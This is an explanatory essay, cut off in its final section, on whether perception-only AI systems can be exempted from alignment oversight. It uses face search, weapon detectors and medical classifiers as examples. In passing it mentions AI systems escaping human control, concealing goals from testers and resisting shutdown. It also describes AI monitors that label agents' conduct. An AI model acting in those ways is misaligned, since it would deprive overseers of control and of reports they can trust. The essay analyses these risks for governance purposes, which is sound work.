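# Can AI systems that only perceive be safely exempted from alignment oversight?

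## What is a perception-only system, and what would it be exempt from?

A perception-only system is an AI system that takes in an image, a recording, a text or a set of data and returns a label, a score, a match or a list of numbers, but takes no action itself. Examples include software that marks a possible tumour on a scan and software that compares a face with a police database. People or other programs decide what to do with the output. Much current work on AI safety is about systems that can act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, distinguishes AI agents from earlier generative models on the ground that agents can act and directly affect their environment. This distinction could suggest that a system that cannot act needs less oversight, or none. Whether that follows depends partly on how the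 system works and partly on what oversight the exemption would remove.

### One face search, from camera to officer

Suppose a shop's camera films a theft. A police officer takes a still of the thief's face from the footage and runs it against photographs of people the police have held in custody. In the UK, those photographs are kept in the Police National Database. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, put the collection at more than 19 million images in December 2025.

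The comparison software has three parts, according to the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). A detector finds the face in the still, then rotates, centres and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels, which is too small to show pores or single hairs. A neural network then converts the small picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Developers train this network on photographs labelled by identity until embeddings of the same person are close together and embeddings of different people are far apart. Finally, a comparator, usually a short piece of code, takes two embeddings and returns a similarity score.

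A common score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in space. *City Sentinel* (2026), a description of a camera surveillance system, gives the usual formula:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Here x is the embedding of the new face and y is the embedding of a stored face. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the length of each arrow, so only direction affects the score. The score is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

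Embeddings in *City Sentinel* have 512 numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Let the thief's face be (2, 1, 2), stored photograph A (1, 2, 2) and stored photograph B (2, −2, 1). Each arrow has length 3, so the divisor is 3 × 3 = 9. The score is (2 + 2 + 4) / 9, or 0.89, for A and (4 − 2 + 2) / 9, or 0.44, for B, so A is the better match.

The scores alone don't settle whether A is the thief. Someone has to set a threshold, the score above which an output counts as a match. A threshold of 0.6 would keep A and drop B, while a threshold of 0.4 would keep both. The National Academies warn against reading a score like 0.89 as an 89% chance that the faces belong to one person, because every developer has its own scale and no standard governs what the values mean. *City Sentinel* reports a match above 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which describes a system for finding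 missing people in crowds, uses a threshold of 0.72 with the same formula and the same family of embeddings, ArcFace.

The number of comparisons matters too. A phone that unlocks for its owner's face makes one comparison, while a police search makes one for every photograph in the collection, and each could wrongly match a lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports searches of police booking photographs after every picture of the person sought had been removed. The highest-scoring wrong match averaged 0.18 among 500 images, 0.25 among 5,000 and 0.41 among about 24,000. Each average covers at most eight people, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values. But 0.41 is above the *City Sentinel* threshold, and 24,000 photographs is a small collection by police standards.

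The search returns a candidate list of stored photographs, ranked by similarity. According to the National Academies, criminal investigators usually set no minimum score, so the system returns a fixed number of top candidates whether or not the thief is in the database. If the thief is absent, everyone on the list is innocent of the theft. The US Department of Justice advised police agencies to set a minimum score and to override it only in exigent circumstances. The academies wrote in 2024 that algorithms could not yet report that a face was missing from the database without becoming worse at finding faces that were there. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) has since shown one feasible method, which uses the positions of the top candidate's other photographs in the ranking.

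An officer then goes through the list, compares faces and decides whether to pass on a name. Police may interview or arrest the person named, and they have arrested the wrong person after such searches.

A pipeline is the whole chain of models, software and people that leads from an input to an action. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, counts human adjudicators among the usual parts of a face recognition system, along with the database and the algorithm. Actuation means carrying out an action in the world or in a computer system, as opposed to supplying information. In the shop theft, the actuation is the arrest, which an officer performs. The same kind of score can also open a door with no person in between. In *Drishti AI-Event Guardian*, a confirmed match sends the missing person's picture and last location to every user of the app on the event grounds. "Perception-only" therefore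 describes one component of a pipeline, not what the rest of it does.

### False alarms and base rates

A face search compares one input with others, while a classifier assigns an input to one of a set of categories, usually by way of a score. For example, a classifier that screens people at a station entrance might sort them into "weapon" and "no weapon". It could produce a false positive, which means detecting something that isn't there, such as a weapon on an unarmed commuter, or a false negative, which means missing something that is there, such as a knife.

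The detector catches 99% of weapons and wrongly flags only 0.1% of unarmed people. If 100,000 people walk through and 5 of them carry a weapon, it will probably catch all 5, but it will also flag about 100 unarmed people. About 5 of the 105 or so alarms, a little under 5%, will be correct.

The cause is the base rate, the share of people screened who really carry a weapon. If p is the base rate, s the share of weapons caught and f the share of unarmed people wrongly flagged, then

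$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

With the same detector, the share of alarms that are right rises from 4.7% where 5 in 100,000 people are armed to 83% where 500 in 100,000 are.

Field data show the same pattern. CBS News reported that in New York's 2024 trial of subway weapon scanners, police counted 118 false positives in 2,749 scans and recovered 12 knives and no guns. If each knife set off an alarm, about 9% of the alarms were correct. It is harder to know how many weapons the scanners missed, because officers have little reason to search people who set off no alarm.

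Two London trials of live face recognition are a closer comparison. Police cameras scanned passers-by for people on a watchlist. In Croydon they scanned almost half a million faces and gave one false alert, according to Statewatch, a civil liberties group. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests. At railway stations the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a campaign group's summary of a newspaper report. The rate of false alerts per face was tiny in both places, but nearly every alert in Croydon was correct and none at the stations was. The most likely reason is that few people on the watchlist passed the station cameras, though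 a stricter threshold could have had a similar effect.

A detector can still be useful when its target is rare, provided that false positives are even rarer. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) reports that the Metropolitan Police's false positive rate in 2024–25 was 0.0003%, about 300 times lower than the hypothetical detector's. Of 2,077 alerts, 2,067 were correct.

### Moving the threshold

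An operator can cut false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more armed people. If a stricter setting cut the invented detector's false alarms from 100 to 10 but lowered the share of armed people it catches from 99% to 80%, four of five armed people would set off an alarm and one would walk through. A looser setting that flags 1% of unarmed people would produce 1,000 false alarms and could catch almost no additional armed people, since the detector already caught nearly all of them at the original setting.

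The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off for the algorithm behind the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory, the country's measurement institute, ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was among about 180,000 stored images and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not.

| Threshold | Person present: search missed them | Person absent: search still returned someone |
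|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 cuts misses by seven percentage points and raises false matches by less than three. Lowering it again to 0.70 cuts misses by less than one more point and raises false matches twelvefold. Most of the test photographs were sharp and well posed, so the system would probably do worse on stills from a shop's ceiling camera at any threshold.

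Which row of that table to choose depends on how much harm comes from missing a suspect and from wrongly listing someone, and the people who choose usually didn't build the model. In 2024 UK police chiefs raised the threshold after a laboratory review found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Wilding and Boffey found that forces complained of lost leads and the chiefs reversed the change the following month.

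### What the exemption would remove

"Exempt" can mean several things, and someone who wants one of them need not want the others.

A legislature could reduce oversight of perception systems by placing them in a lower risk tier. The maker of the weapon detector would then have fewer legal duties, such as keeping technical files or submitting to outside assessment, but could still test the detector as rigorously as it wanted. Existing laws may classify systems by criteria other than whether they act. The EU AI Act, for example, classifies them largely by intended use.

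A developer could also leave out alignment testing, whatever the law says about tiers. Suppose most of the armed people in the detector's training pictures wore heavy coats. The detector might then score well by reacting to coats, and test pictures from the same source would not expose the fault. Finding it takes a separate test of what the detector reacts to, with pictures of armed people in shirts and unarmed people in coats, and a developer who left out alignment testing would not run that test.

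Finally, an operator could stop monitoring the system after deployment. Nobody would then count the alarms, check how many were right or record threshold changes. For the weapon detector, this omission could do the most harm. The share of alarms that are right at a given station depends on who walks through it, so no laboratory can measure it in advance. The police chiefs' two threshold changes also came long after any test by the developer.

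A low-stakes system may need some kinds of oversight but not others. Software that reads totals off receipts in an accounts office hardly needs a strict legal tier or a special study of what it has learned. A monthly count of misread totals is still worth having, because it would reveal errors caused by a supplier changing its receipt layout.

### Alignment oversight and ordinary checks

Alignment oversight is the testing, monitoring and accountability meant to ensure that a system does what its makers and the people it affects intend. It overlaps with older kinds of check but differs from them. An accuracy check measures how often a system's output is correct on a set of test cases, and the coat-spotting detector could pass one. A product-safety check assesses whether a product can hurt someone in foreseeable use, whatever its maker intended.

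*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) separates safety from alignment. It treats alignment, which means meeting an intent, as one more system requirement, and defines safety as preventing harm, including harm from a system that meets its specification. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car is required to move into the correct lane for its turn, while the safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if that would force other road users to brake, speed up or swerve beyond a stated limit. A weapon detector could likewise do what its makers intended and still cause harm if armed guards rushed in at every false alarm.

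Other writers use "alignment" more broadly. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies several rival meanings of the word. One is task reliability, which means that a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks users give it. By that definition, alignment applies to classifiers, and an accuracy test is an alignment test. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which is about military AI, includes a system's outputs and bias in alignment, along with its objectives. If alignment concerns only the goals a system pursues, there is little to align in a face matcher.

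Whether to exempt a system may therefore depend on the kind of check. A regulator could reasonably drop alignment testing for the receipt reader and keep the accuracy test. Exempting a tumour detector from product-safety rules because it does not operate on anyone would be much harder to defend. Khlaaf complains that builders who treat safety as a matter of meeting intent have been able to abdicate responsibility for it. An exemption from "alignment" could do similar damage if the people applying it took the word to include safety.

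Some systems are borderline cases. A ranking is perception-only because it is a set of scores in order, although whoever sets its length also decides which candidates an officer will see. A recommendation such as "search this person" falls just outside the definition because it names an action and leaves its reader less to judge. A language model that only labels text, for example to sort complaints by subject, is perception-only in that use. The same model is no longer perception-only if it is given access to a mailbox, so an exemption would have to apply to a particular use and end when that use changes. The most difficult case is a language model that labels other AI systems' behavior. Frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A monitor may only label an agent's conduct as safe or unsafe,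 but oversight of the agent depends on that label.

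## What is the case for exempting systems that do not act?

Much of the case for exemption comes from a debate about superintelligent AI. Researchers who feared that such a system might turn against its users asked whether one could be built to only supply information. If that limit would make even a superintelligent system safe, the same reasoning should apply to far less capable software that matches faces or marks tumours.

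### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings, and the program has no goal that it could advance by misleading the driver.

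Karnofsky described tools and agents as differing in their instructions. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it to the user along with its likely results and the alternatives. Programmers can separate these steps in most existing software, so he thought they could leave out the instruction to execute. Some people had objected that a tool would have to act to gather data. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend that people collect more.

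A face matcher fits this argument better than Google Maps does, because it ranks photographs rather than actions, so its output contains no plan for anyone to execute. But Karnofsky did not claim enough to justify an exemption. He called tools "dangerous", though much safer than agents, and accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first. He saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery. He was also advising on which kind of AI to build, rather than which kind to inspect.

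Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied a similar idea to AI as a whole in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He observed that studies of superintelligence usually imagined a single mind pursuing a goal. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is a large collection of systems that each perform a task, including developing new systems. Together they could do whatever people expect of a general intelligence. EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* describes agents as one class of product and agency as an optional feature.

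A tumour detector is a typical service in Drexler's sense. In his slides for a 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he calls the view "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive part gives no reason to think any particular service works well. A chain of services can also end in an action that none of them takes alone.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the most developed version of the argument in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true and pursues no goal. They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). In their view, a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most risks of losing control.

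Developers usually train a classifier by log likelihood, a scoring rule that favours putting high probability on the correct label. Bengio and colleagues hold that such a classifier is not goal-directed, but that it does have a preference if its developers put twice as much weight on one category.

A small calculation shows what they mean. Let p be the share of scans with a certain appearance that really show a tumour, q the probability of a tumour that the classifier returns for them, and w the weight on tumours. Training looks for the q that minimises

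$$-\,w\,p\,\log q \;-\; (1-p)\,\log(1-q)$$

and the minimum lies at

$$q = \frac{w\,p}{w\,p + (1-p)}$$

If p is 20% and w is 1, the classifier returns 20%, the true share. If w is 2, it returns 0.4 / 1.2, or 33%. Developers often use such weights when the category that matters is rare, as with tumours or weapons. Many ordinary classifiers therefore have a preference by this definition, though they can't plan or act on it.

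An operator can produce the same effect without retraining by lowering the threshold. The weighted classifier with a threshold of 50% and the unweighted classifier with a threshold of 33% both flag every scan whose true chance of a tumour is above one in three. Either way, overseers need to check whether people have struck the right balance between false alarms and misses, even if the machine isn't scheming.

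Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, went on to give the argument a mathematical form. Their central condition is "consequence-invariant" training. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never adjust or select it according to what its predictions brought about. Without that signal, training has no direct reason to favour answers that steer the world. The authors then prove a bound:

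$$\text{chance of a dangerous predictor} \;\le\; C \times R$$

Here "dangerous" means likely to cause a specified serious harm even when a safety filter checks the answers. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the training objective about equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training could accidentally increase that share. To use invented figures, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R and C should be small because a harmful plan would take many coordinated wrong answers, but the theorem doesn't give values for R or C.

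A tumour detector that learned once from a fixed set of labelled scans meets the central condition, but ordinary maintenance could change that. If a hospital tries three versions and keeps the one after which doctors ordered the fewest biopsies, it has selected a detector for its effect on doctors. That detector may be better, or it may only reassure them. Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing versions by results measured after deployment, though they allow developers to add later observations to the data for a new training run. One such choice is very unlikely to create a scheming detector. But anyone who claimed an exemption on these grounds would have to show how they update the system, which is itself a form of oversight.

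Supporters of the Scientist AI proposal do not ask for an exemption. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues wrote that people could misuse a Scientist AI or turn it into an agent, and that preventing this would also take legislation and international treaties. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) expect that access will have to be restricted and regulated. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the design as a complement to independent verification and operational controls.

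### Advice that people follow

A system that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who use its answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and discussed a troublesome form, performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the event it is about.

Suppose an AI publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance becomes 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, so training for accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the AI gives. The 2026 paper's solution is to have the surrounding software choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the answer that commits least about the future, but they consider it an open problem to ensure that a predictor accurately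 answers questions about what would happen if it gave a particular forecast.

Most perception does not affect what is being perceived. A face matcher's score has no effect on whether two photographs show the same person. A dropout predictor's score, however, may well affect whether a pupil leaves school early, if teachers see it and treat the pupil differently. The argument that prediction is harmless is therefore stronger for the face matcher. A rule based only on the form of the output would miss this difference, because both systems return a number and take no action.

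Accurate outputs can also do harm when many people follow them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a much-cited essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, returns to Karnofsky's example of driving directions. Directions are meant to be followed, and when many drivers follow them, traffic changes. Branwen mentions Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's journey slower.

In a standard example, 4,000 drivers cross a town by two routes. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 45 + 20 = 65 minutes. Then an app shows everyone a very short link that lets them take both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, so the link is the fastest choice for each driver whatever the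 others do. They all take it, and each journey now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, although the app gave every driver correct information. A purely perceptual system, such as a map that only coloured roads by how busy they were, could have the same result if it showed the link as clear, even though it would pass any test of its accuracy.

### Whether tools stay tools

Gwern mainly argues that tools will lose out to agents. The essay's definition of a tool includes image classifiers, so the claim also applies to systems that only perceive.

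Part of the argument is economic. If a person's check takes up a share h of the time needed for a decision, and better software makes the rest s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{s}}$$

If a person's work takes up half the time in a process, software that is ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and no software can more than double the speed of the process. The better the software, the more a company gains by removing the person. Gwern also argues that agents should be more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from and how to use its computation, so it should learn more efficiently than a system that takes whatever data it is given. An agent can also refrain from acting, so Gwern reasons that the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

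This is a forecast about what people will build and buy, and it is most convincing where speed decides who wins, as in high-frequency trading. It doesn't show that a tumour detector will turn into an agent by itself. Someone would have to rebuild it or connect it to something that acts, and an exemption could end then. Gwern also grants that regulation may slow the shift to agents. Lighter rules for tools might even help by giving companies a reason to keep a person in the process, though they would equally give companies a reason to keep one there in name only.

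Other critics focus on planning systems. *Tools want to become agents* describes an owner who asks a tool for the best plan that the owner's resources allow. Those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that if agents are restricted while language models are promoted as tools, people will build agents anyway, and the planning ability already present in the tools will make those agents more dangerous. Neither objection applies directly to a face matcher, because it can't recommend a plan.

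The case for exemption is less clear for language models that label text. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book on AI risk, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. A general model used to sort complaints by subject keeps the abilities it gained in that training, even though the job needs few of them. The argument that a system forms no plans is therefore much stronger for a small model that can only classify than for a large one used for the same task.

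### Tiers based on autonomy

Some proposals make the amount of oversight depend on how independently a system can act. *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, counts how many of three qualities a system has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
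|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Official approval of a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | Mathematical proof that the system meets its specification |
| 4 | Above a set amount of computing power | Prohibited for now | Prohibited for now |

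The proposal lists image classifiers as an example of systems without strong autonomy. They aren't general either, so their tier depends on intelligence, which here means matching human experts at whatever the system does best. A tumour detector that is worse than a radiologist is in Tier 0, which the institute would leave unregulated. One that is as good as a radiologist is in Tier 1, along with the protein-folding system AlphaFold, and would face audits.

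The institute proposes exempting only the weaker classifiers. That makes sense if the danger is that people lose control of a powerful system, but not if it is a missed tumour, because the detector that misses more tumours would get less scrutiny.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) also argues that risks to people grow as users hand over control. It ranks systems by how much the model decides about what a program does next. The lowest level is a simple processor, whose output does not affect the program's flow, and the highest is an agent that writes and runs its own code. A classifier that shows its label to a person belongs at the lowest level. If the same label decides whether a door opens, the classifier moves up a level, even though the model is unchanged. The paper argues against building the highest level, but that does not imply that the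 lowest can be ignored.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. A pure classifier would score low on autonomy, goal complexity and generality. Its efficacy is harder to rate because it has almost none by itself but may have a great deal through the officer or doctor who relies on it. The framework only describes agents, so low scores make a classifier a marginal case of an agent but are not grounds for exempting it from oversight.

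Autonomy is a reasonable guide to how likely a system is to do something nobody chose, but a poor guide to how many people a mistake will affect. A shopping agent can take dozens of unsupervised steps and waste one customer's money, whereas a face matcher that does not act may search millions of photographs every day.

### Scarce scrutiny

Classifiers filter spam, read number plates, sort parcels and focus cameras. Inspecting all of them would cost a great deal, find little, and take experts away from systems that could do serious harm. This practical argument for exemption doesn't depend on any theory of agency. The Future of Life Institute justifies its lowest tier on the grounds that strict requirements on low-risk systems would limit their benefits.

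Suppose a regulator has 2,000 days of expert time a year to oversee 100 agents and 10,000 classifiers. If it divided the time equally, each system would get about a fifth of a day, which is too little to learn anything. If it exempted every classifier, each agent would get 20 days. But if 50 of the classifiers inform arrests, diagnoses or similar decisions, the regulator could examine those too and still spend about 13 days on each of the 150 systems. Nearly all of the saving comes from exempting the 9,950 low-stakes classifiers, so the regulator doesn't need to exempt the other 50.

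Scarcity is thus a much stronger reason to sort systems by what is at stake than by whether they act. It is also a better reason for light checks than for no checks. The institute itself points out that even sandwich makers must show that their products are safe, although sandwiches are not tested as strictly as nuclear reactors.

Supporters of exemption can also argue that product, privacy and discrimination laws generally apply to a company or public body whether or not its software acts. A seller may be liable for a defective scanner, and an employer usually can't defend an unlawful hiring decision by saying it relied on a software score. Additional AI rules could therefore duplicate existing duties.

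The argument that existing law can replace new rules is persuasive where the injured person can see what went wrong. A driver fined because of a faulty number-plate reader will notice and complain. But a patient whose tumour software missed may never learn that software was involved, and a person wrongly flagged by a system can't tell whether it makes that mistake more often with people of their race. UK police chiefs learned of such a pattern in their own face searches from a laboratory review. Existing law is a better substitute for new rules when someone already keeps the records a claimant would need.

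### Which risks remain

By these arguments, a narrow classifier trained on fixed data is very unlikely to conceal a goal from its testers, gather resources or resist being switched off, because it has no plans and no means to carry them out. A developer could reasonably skip tests for such behaviour in a tumour detector. The case is weaker for a general language model used for labelling, and for any system that its developers keep adjusting according to how people respond to it.

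The argument does not cover ordinary error. The 2026 proof by Bengio and colleagues excludes mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, and it concerns harms that a single wrong prediction is unlikely to cause. But a single wrong match can lead to a wrongful arrest. A detector may also have learned the wrong cue from its training pictures, and neither failure requires the system to plan.

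The proof also does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Fortune (2026) reported Bengio's view that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and that a technical solution is not enough. Better accuracy can make the misuse of face recognition worse, because a government that wants to identify everyone at a protest is better served by a matcher that makes no mistakes.

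## In what sense can a perception system be misaligned?

A tumour detector has no goals of its own, but training may not give its builders what they want. Training adjusts the detector until it scores well on something measurable, usually agreement with a set of labels. The detector is misaligned if it scores well but still doesn't do what people need. This can happen in at least four ways, none of which requires the detector to plan or conceal anything.

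### The wrong target

Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they train a model on a measurable substitute, called a proxy label. The best-known failure of this approach involves a predictor that worked from insurance records, not images. US health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that offer extra appointments and dedicated nurses to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the predictor's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

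Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

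The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to lower trust in the health system. If R is the risk score, C the cost and H the number of illnesses, the pattern was roughly

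$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{White}] \quad\text{but}\quad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{White}]$$

where E is the average among patients with a given score. The left side is what the developer would check to see whether training had worked, and it looked fine. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. A more accurate cost predictor would have had the same fault, because the difference in illness lay in the costs themselves.

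The researchers trained new predictors on the hospital's data, again without race, and found that changing the label made a large difference. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The second predictor was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost predictor. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health, which removed more than 80% of the bias by one measure.

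Image classifiers have proxy labels too. *RoentMod* (2025), which describes a tool for editing chest X-rays, notes that developers typically train current X-ray models on labels derived from radiologists' written reports. A report records what a radiologist noticed and thought worth writing down. A model could therefore predict reports very well and still miss a condition that radiologists tend not to mention.

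### Shortcuts

Even with correct labels, a model can learn the wrong cue. This fault is usually called shortcut learning, after *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020). A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. One dataset combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the marker that shows left and right, therefore separated the COVID-19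 patients from the others.

The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half their performance on X-rays from Spain. The researchers then swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The new marker multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the healthy patient by about a million (an increase of 13.85 in log odds). Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the odds about 700-fold.

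Using simpler networks didn't reduce the loss of performance, and neither did training on a second dataset whose images all came from one Spanish region. Testing at a new hospital can also miss a shortcut if it works there. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex at any hospital, so if men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both places, a network could gain accuracy by detecting men. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. They tested copies of published designs rather than products in clinical use, so their results show how easily the fault arises but don't measure how many patients it affected.

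Some shortcuts make a classifier fail on the patients who most need it. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) warns that a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Suppose 80 of 100 test patients with a pneumothorax already have a drain. A classifier that only recognises drains would find 80% of cases, which might look acceptable, but it would miss all 20 untreated patients.

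That paper also describes a method meant to make shortcuts easier to find. It splits the internal activity of an X-ray model into 12,288 features and keeps the 120 that best separate patients with a pneumothorax from those without. A language model then rates how likely each feature is to be irrelevant to the disease. This could help where developers don't know in advance which cue to suspect, though it relies on the language model to determine what counts as medical evidence.

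Current models still have this fault. *RoentMod* tested diagnostic models by changing real X-rays while keeping the patient's anatomy, and its results indicate that state-of-the-art models may use shortcuts. The paper suggests that models trained on many diagnoses at once may learn to use one as a sign of another. When other researchers edited images to remove the object that a model is supposed to outline, models often outlined something anyway, according to *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026). *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes shortcut use in medical AI as well established, but says that researchers still don't know how networks carry it out internally.

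### Equal scores, different behaviour

A shortcut is something a particular model has learned, whereas underspecification is a weakness in the training and testing procedure. It means that several models fit the data equally well, and no one can tell from the test which will work in use.

Take the weapon detector from earlier, and suppose every armed person in its pictures wears a heavy coat and every unarmed person wears a shirt. Let k be 1 if the picture shows the outline of a weapon and 0 if not, and let c be 1 for a coat and 0 for a shirt. A detector could combine the cues as

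$$\text{score} = w\,k + (1-w)\,c$$

with w anywhere between 0 and 1. Since k and c are always equal in these pictures, the score is correct whatever w is, and any test with pictures from the same source gives every version 100%. In July an armed man arrives in a T-shirt. Now k is 1 and c is 0, so the score is simply w. With a threshold of 0.5, a detector with w = 0.8 raises the alarm and one with w = 0.3 lets him through.

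In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found this problem in real training procedures. They trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, a number that affects details such as the model's starting values. The models did about equally well on ordinary test data but could differ considerably on "stress tests" that imitated conditions of use. For instance, the performance of classifiers for diabetic eye disease varied much more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from training.

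This matters for oversight because developers retrain their models. A regulator that has examined one version of a detector can't assume the next version will behave the same way, even if the developer used the same data and reports the same accuracy.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found a similar pattern in large general models. It tested six of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, each with a short case description and at least one image, and then repeated the questions without the images. Models that had scored similarly with the images scored very differently without them. This is a looser comparison than the one by D'Amour and colleagues, because the models came from different companies and differed in much more than a random seed. But a hospital choosing between two models with equal scores would likewise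 be unable to tell from the scores which one was using the scan.

### What an embedding puts close together

Systems that search or rank often compare embeddings rather than output labels that could be wrong. Their results depend on which inputs the model has placed close together, and training can produce unwanted groupings along with useful ones.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three text-embedding models as CV screeners, using 554 real CVs and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They made versions of each CV that differed only in the name at the top. The first names were associated with Black or White men or women, and the surname was always Williams. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each CV and each job description and kept the top 10% of CVs. An unbiased model should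 have selected each group equally often.

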